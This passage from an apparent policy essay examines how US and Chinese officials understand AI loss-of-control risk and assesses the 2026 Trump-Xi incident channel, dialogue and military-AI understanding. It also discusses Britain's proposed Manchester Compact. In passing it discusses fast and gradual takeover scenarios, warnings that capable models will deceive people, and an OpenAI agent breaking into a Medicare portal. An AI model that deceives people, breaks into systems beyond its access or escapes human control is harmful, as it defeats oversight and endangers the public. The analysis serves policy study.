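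China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, seems to worry more about the country's enemies than about AI itself. In September he published a list of six AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first risk was to political and ideological security, from people who use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

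The harms Chen describes would reach China first, some suddenly through cyberattacks and others slowly through changes in what people believe. In both cases, people would be directing the AI. He took a similar view in April, when he listed the great-power technology contest among six threats to the country, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

Chen doesn't want China to slow down either. His article, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". The government's AI Plus plan, which Cowhig also describes, aims to spread AI through industry, schools, hospitals, law enforcement and city management. This would be a strange plan for Chinese leaders to adopt if their greatest fear were humans gradually losing control of institutions.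 They may believe that the Party can supervise AI as it has supervised the internet.

### What "loss of control" means in China

Technical experts produced China's most detailed official account of the danger, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that the Framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. They treat it as a guide to the views of technical experts and policy advisers, which may differ from Xi's.

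The new version of the Framework added a principle on preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calling this a "major leap". Wang wrote that the Framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. That last aim implies at least some people around the Framework take extinction seriously.

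The Framework also covers a slower danger. A passage quoted in Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes capital, technology and data becoming more important to the economy while "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished". The 2024 version had described AI more blandly as transforming "traditional views on employment". Kulveit and colleagues start their account of gradual disempowerment from the same decline in the value of labor.

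*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of loss of control in Chinese literature. Chinese writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of their definition of control counts as loss of control.

Under that approach, almost everything depends on how control is defined. Arcesati notes that "controllable" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the first sense, a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party would be out of control even if it did what its user asked. In the third, an American model might count as uncontrollable because of its origin, even if it followed every instruction.

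In 2022 the computer scientist Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, spoke of losing control in a broad sense, meaning that neural networks are hard to control and explain. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him as saying that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to emphasise the problem.

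The Party may be moving towards its own broad definition of human control. Arcesati describes an essay in its main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, that seemed to count preserving human judgement and power as part of human control. Under that definition, a country could lose control without any AI disobeying an order. Officials who accepted this definition might worry more about dependence on AI than about a system escaping from a laboratory.

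English-language definitions also differ, as the European and Singaporean ones show, but the differences could cause more trouble between rivals. Two delegations might both promise to prevent loss of control, while one means a superintelligence that nobody can switch off and the other means AI-written political rumours. Tsinghua CISS reports that American and Chinese experts are still discussing terminology and loss-of-control risks in unofficial talks.

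### What Chinese experts worry about

Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, twice asked roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank AI risks over the coming decade. In early 2024, participants ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven. Two years later they ranked it second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of everything else. Sheehan says the list included catastrophic risk, so the people who inform Chinese regulation seem to worry more about gradual harm at home than about catastrophe.

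Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific". With only 12 participants, the ranking could change if two or three of them changed their minds, and they may not have revealed what they really thought. Asking about the next ten years may also have favoured familiar problems. Someone could think a takeover unlikely by 2036 but still consider it the most important danger of the century.

Sheehan traces part of the new concern about jobs to Wuhan, where Baidu was introducing robotaxis. In June 2024, a taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later, a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously injured, and the online argument grew. Several members of the policy community told Sheehan that the episode made officials take job losses seriously.

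The episode was a small warning shot, and Chinese officials responded to it as a threat to social stability. The government has since called for assessments of how AI applications affect employment, and a national standard now explains how to conduct them, but companies are not yet required to do so. A labour arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company could not dismiss someone merely because AI could do the job. But Xi opposes generous welfare payments, so Chinese workers who lost their income gradually might get more retraining than money.

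Some Chinese scientists have thought about both speeds. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, distinguishes sudden dangers that everyone notices at once, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. In 2024 he expected it to take about 20 years to develop AI that could do anything a person can. A government that relied on that forecast would think it had much more time than most of the American forecasters we quoted earlier expect.

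Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He has since argued for building stronger defenses instead of limiting AI's capabilities. Logogram notes that Huang's institute has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, and his laboratory has done some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

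Others are more pessimistic. MIRI quotes Yi Zeng, a scientist who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Their prominence shows that Beijing tolerates such warnings, though it may not accept them.

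### Each side's view of the other

CAP suggests that Beijing fears American AI more than its own. CAP thinks the Communist Party "likely" believes that it has Chinese laboratories under control, and that the greatest danger would come from an American company that rushed out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors. CAP infers this from the Party's interest in staying in power, which a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten. It does not quote a Chinese official who ranks the two risks.

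Some evidence supports the inference. The year's best-known break-ins involved American models, and the ones Chen named were American too. In early September, the state broadcaster CCTV argued in a post that Washington should investigate its own companies, such as Anthropic, and let third parties audit them before asking China to restrict its models. Many observers took the post as China's conditions for talks.

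But Chen was writing about hacking tools rather than runaway AI, and CCTV's demand would have been useful in negotiations whatever Beijing believed. The Framework's concern about the abuse of open-source models also applies to China's own companies, which release many such models. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to tighten pre-release testing and limit what Chinese companies can release. Beijing would have less reason to impose such limits and tests if its leaders were sure they had those companies under control.

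American officials have somewhat different fears. Trump and Bessent worry that China will win the race or refuse to slow down, and White House officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. In the statements we have described, no American official predicts that a Chinese AI will escape control. CAP even suggests that people may be less likely to lose control of Chinese frontier models than of American ones.

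It would be bad for cooperation if both governments came to think that only the other side's AI was dangerous. In our earlier payoff example, two states that both faced a C of 3 would pause without a treaty. Suppose instead that each believes its own racing adds only a 2% chance of catastrophe, while its rival's still adds 15%. Each would then expect these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
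|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.37 |
| This state races | 0.82 | −0.08 |

Each state's confidence in its own engineers has turned the race into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. A mutual pause would be stable only if C were above 19.1, compared with 1.77 when each state accepts that its own AI is as dangerous as its rival's. One government with this confidence is enough to prevent a stable pause, because it would race even if the other held back.

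The next table gives our reading of what each group assumes. Most entries are inferences from a few public statements.

| Group | Sudden or gradual? | Whose AI? | Who suffers first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Dismisses a sudden takeover; does not discuss a gradual one | Mainly fears that China will lead | The United States, if it falls behind |
| Senior US officials | Mostly sudden attacks | Any powerful model in the wrong hands | Unclear |
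| US company leaders and staff who want to slow down | Fairly sudden, as AI speeds up AI research | Their own companies' and their rivals' | Probably everyone |
| Xi | Unclear, but expects some time to respond | Does not specify | Does not specify |
| China's Ministry of State Security | Both, through cyberattacks and political rumours | Models that hostile people control, including American ones | China, especially the Party |
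| Authors of Framework 2.0 | Both | Includes open-source models | Workers in the gradual case; unclear in the sudden one |
| Chinese policy experts in Sheehan's survey | Mostly gradual | Probably AI in everyday use in China | Probably Chinese workers and internet users |

In both countries, the officials closest to security policy mostly fear people who use AI as a weapon. That fear gives the two governments a reason to cooperate against terrorists and criminals, but also a reason to try to stay ahead of each other. Fear of AI escaping everyone's control would be a better reason for mutual restraint, but it is more common among scientists and company staff than among the people who would negotiate an agreement.

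### Belief or bargaining?

Leaders may express concern about AI because they are worried or because saying so helps them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches on AI, if at all. As Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign governments and customers that China shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

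Xi's talk of control might reflect growing confidence in Chinese models as well as fear of what they could do. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, Chinese leaders loosen regulation when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. They tightened it in 2020, when China led in facial recognition, and loosened it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

According to Logogram, Chinese scientists' warnings are probably not propaganda for foreigners. Most of the speeches and articles it cites are in Chinese, and many of the speakers addressed entirely Chinese audiences. Experts avoid contradicting the Party, but they have considerable freedom to comment when it has not settled on a position. Some experts may still talk about safety mainly to appear farsighted, especially if they took it up recently and have little to say about it.

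The motives of American company leaders are just as hard to judge. Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If company leaders expect regulation to hurt their companies, asking for it is good evidence that they are afraid. But rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, and Amodei's proposals would have slowed China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

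Trump had political reasons to change his tone in November. Data centres had become a major issue in the midterm elections, which took place a few days before the interview, and he gave up little by offering to work with Democrats on guardrails. His earlier hoax posts may have been bargaining too. Xi was due in Washington the following week, and if Trump wanted concessions from him, he would not have wanted to look desperate for a slowdown.

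Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of its fears than speeches. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing seriously fears losing control of AI. If Beijing does, there might be a 90% chance that Xi would give a speech like the one in July. If it does not, there might still be a 60% chance, because he might want to reassure other countries. The speech should then raise the observer's estimate only to 39%.

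Suppose Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing their strongest models for anyone to download. China would lose some of the users and influence those models have won it around the world. If a frightened government had a 40% chance of doing this and an unworried one only 10%, the estimate would rise from 39% to 72%. But Arcesati points out that Beijing might also restrict releases to keep Chinese technology from foreigners. If that motive raised an unworried government's chance of acting to 30%, the estimate would rise only to 46%.

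By the same standard, the American licensing system is better evidence of concern than anything Trump said to CBS. It delayed American products while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, a sacrifice for an administration that wants to beat China. The system probably reflects a fear of hackers more than a fear of takeover. An order letting government inspectors examine models during training would be a clearer sign that Washington expected a loss of control to begin inside a laboratory.

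Total spending on AI is a poor guide to what governments believe about losing control of it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese authorities created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, many of which later served the national AI plan. A government that thought a takeover impossible would spend heavily to win the race, but so might one that feared a takeover and was certain its rival would not stop. The share spent on keeping AI under control would reveal more, but we know of no comparable figures for the two governments.

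## Do the US-China agreements of 2026 match those assumptions?

The agreements match what security officials in both countries seem to fear most, which is a sudden but survivable incident such as an AI cyberattack or a military accident. They would do little to prevent a fast takeover, because none of the published terms limits how powerful AI may become. Outside military decisions, they also let each country give AI as much work and authority as it likes.

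### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. Relations over AI were already poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

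The talks became more concrete on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept its chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

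Xi met Trump in Washington on 24 September. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

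China confirmed both measures in almost the same words as the United States, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions side by side. The White House had announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference matters little, since the US administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It matters more that nobody has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

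The two governments agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

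Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on chip sales to China. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

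The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That could cover weapons, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's request rather than a joint commitment. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), more than a week later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

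### What each measure could prevent

The ratings in this table are inferences from the published wording.

| Measure | Gradual loss of control | Regional loss of control | Fast takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, including testing methods | Some help, if officials share what they learn about dependence on AI | Some help, if tests catch a dangerous model before it spreads | Little, unless testing starts during training |
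| Incident channel | Little, because there may be no single incident to report | The most useful measure, if the affected state reports early | Very little |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Little | Useful if an AI failure looks like an attack | Might prevent a war during the confusion |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Some help, if officers really decide | Useful against accidental escalation | Little, if the officers trust a misaligned AI's advice |
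| "Minimum guardrails" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limits on AI development | Would help, but not agreed | Would help, but not agreed | Would help most, but not agreed |

The two governments can use the incident channel to pass on a warning only after somebody has noticed the problem. Suppose the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into had belonged to China. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record that break-in. If it had told Washington at once, and Washington had called Beijing a day later, the warning would have arrived after about 55 days. Australia's prime minister's office waited 92. A 55-day delay would have left Beijing five weeks to respond in a three-month takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, but the call would have come more than a month after the end of a three-week takeover.

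Even the 55 days depend on the company reporting promptly. Unlike with nuclear weapons, private companies run the most dangerous AI experiments. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, doubts that the channel will do much to reduce competition, because he expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage. Lim and Kok list the private sector's absence from the plan as a gap.

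A government may also hesitate to use the channel, because reporting an accident would reveal its weaknesses to a rival. Communication between the two countries has also failed in past crises. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, a refusal that a working phone line could not have prevented.

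The government that receives a call has to decide whether to believe it. If an American AI disabled a Chinese port, Washington might truthfully say that nobody had ordered the attack, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack itself. A warning is more convincing when it arrives before the victim has noticed the attack, because a deliberate attacker would rarely reveal an attack that was still secret. A fast warning therefore helps with trust as well as repairs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and a classification of incidents would help clarify intentions early in a crisis.

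The military understanding has the clearest connection to a published scenario. A rule that a person must approve "any" military decision could have stopped the launch of jamming drones that starts Stix and colleagues' $5.5 trillion conflict, if that person had understood China's manoeuvres better than the AI did. But Bessent also described the rule more narrowly, as a ban on AI acting autonomously in "major military actions", and a commander could easily decide that launching jamming drones is not a major action.

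Human approval can also become a formality. An officer who has to approve 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each one. The takeover in *AI 2027* would not break the rule, because officials there follow the AI's advice.

Limits on development would address a fast takeover most directly, because they could stop anyone from building an AI capable of one. They might cap the computing power used to improve AI, as Larsen and Dean propose, or ban automated AI research above some level. No such limit appears in the White House terms that Yonhap quotes, in China's matching passage on AI or in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen. A secret limit is possible but unlikely, since Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. American chip controls restrict development only in China, and Beijing did not agree to them.

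### Do beliefs about speed explain the result?

The two governments agreed to a phone line, shared testing methods and human approval of attacks. These measures would make most sense to governments that expect dangerous incidents they can contain. They did not agree to limits on training or inspectors inside laboratories, which they would probably want soon if they expected a fast takeover. Nor did they agree to keep enough staff to run ministries without AI. They might have done so if they expected a gradual loss of control, so that neither had to automate just to keep up with the other.

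The lack of measures against gradual loss is weaker evidence of the governments' views than the lack of limits, because a government can act against gradual loss on its own. It can decide how much its tax office relies on AI, and China has started to deal with job losses through its own rules. A government needs a rival's help only if it fears falling behind. Washington and Beijing may therefore worry more about gradual harm than their joint statements suggest.

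The pace of the diplomacy also implies that both sides think they have time. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Nuclear diplomacy went roughly the same way, with the United States and the Soviet Union setting up their hotline in 1963 and signing their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972. If AI diplomacy took the same nine years, the first limits would arrive in 2035. That might be soon enough for a danger that builds over twenty years, but Paul Christiano thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

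None of this proves that leaders signed the agreements because of their beliefs about takeover speed. Leaders who thought a takeover impossible could have signed the same terms, because the terms required so little of them. Leaders who feared a fast takeover but were sure that the other side would cheat on any limit could also have signed, since they might gladly accept a hotline while they kept racing.

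### Other explanations for a modest agreement

Mistrust is an obvious possible explanation. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. Bessent proposed the incident channel only 12 days later, so mistrust did not prevent every kind of cooperation, but it may have led the two sides to choose measures that need little trust. Sun said the channel is such a measure because it requires them only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

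The difficulty of verification only partly explains the lack of an agreed limit on training. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what the chips in a data centre are computing, so checking a limit on training would require inspectors or monitoring devices. Yet a promise to keep people involved in military decisions is even harder to check, because an army could remove the human step with a software update on the first day of a war. According to Bessent, the leaders agreed to it anyway. It probably helped that the promise requires almost no sacrifice in peacetime, while a limit on training would slow both countries' progress from the first day. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed such a limit in these talks, so there is no known rejection to explain, though the difficulty of verification may have discouraged them from raising the idea.

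Trade explains the timing of the agreements better than their content. The September summit also dealt with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal and shortages of rare earths. The trade truce was due to expire in January. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argued after the Beijing summit that Xi wanted to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. An AI hotline was something both leaders could announce without making concessions on trade.

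Trade concessions could also have secured a stronger agreement, because a state that feels less exposed to loss of control may want something in return for restraint. But the concession Beijing would probably value most is access to advanced chips, which would help China build more powerful AI. Washington left chips out of the September proposal and tightened its restrictions on them in November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the strains on relations after Shenzhen.

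The leaders' own aims explain the lack of limits more directly. Trump does not want to give up the American lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

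Domestic politics strengthens these aims in the United States, where Trump has presented himself as the president who will win the AI race. It may also weaken them, since voters worried about AI give him a reason to talk about guardrails, as he did after the midterms. A vague agreement lets him tell those voters that he has discussed safety with Xi, and tell technology companies that nothing will slow them down.

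Fear of military accidents best explains what the two sides agreed to. A war that began with a misread radar signal would be disastrous for both, whether or not AI could take over. Their armed forces also already know how to negotiate about accidents. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends that idea to other military decisions, though with less precise wording.

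Beliefs about takeover may still matter indirectly. A president who dismisses the danger sees only drawbacks in a limit, so he has no reason to work on verification or offer China anything for its agreement. If he came to fear a fast takeover, mistrust and verification would become the main obstacles. The two governments have hardly begun to test whether they could overcome them.

### Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact"

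The American and Chinese arrangements exclude countries that do not lead AI development. Britain would receive no warning through the channel if an American AI escaped, and the British government cannot order a laboratory in California to stop. Britain would share the loss in a fast takeover, and in a gradual one it could become dependent on foreign models long before the United States lost control of its own.

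On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, reports his warning that AI may soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

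Burnham's warning describes a possible fast takeover, but most of his remedies suit a slower one. Disclosure to all G20 members would help a country in Australia's position, but not necessarily Bangladesh or the Philippines, which are not members. Independent checks could help with a fast takeover if inspectors saw models during training and had the power to stop training. The four subjects do not include a limit on development, which a country as exposed as Britain and without a leading company would have good reason to want. Burnham may have left it out because Washington would refuse.

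The United States may refuse the weaker version too, since Stan reports that it has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Xi's language about human control is close to Burnham's, so China might sign a general statement, but that would commit it to very little. Time is also short. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so a compact might not exist until the end of 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not.

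Britain has some influence of its own because Google DeepMind is based in London, although an American company owns it. But according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If the G20 cannot agree, Britain could join other countries that import AI in requiring every company that sells them AI to report serious incidents within days. American and Chinese companies would then have to comply or lose those customers, whatever their governments had signed. The rule would have to cover models that companies use only internally, because the model that broke into Medicare's portal was never on sale.
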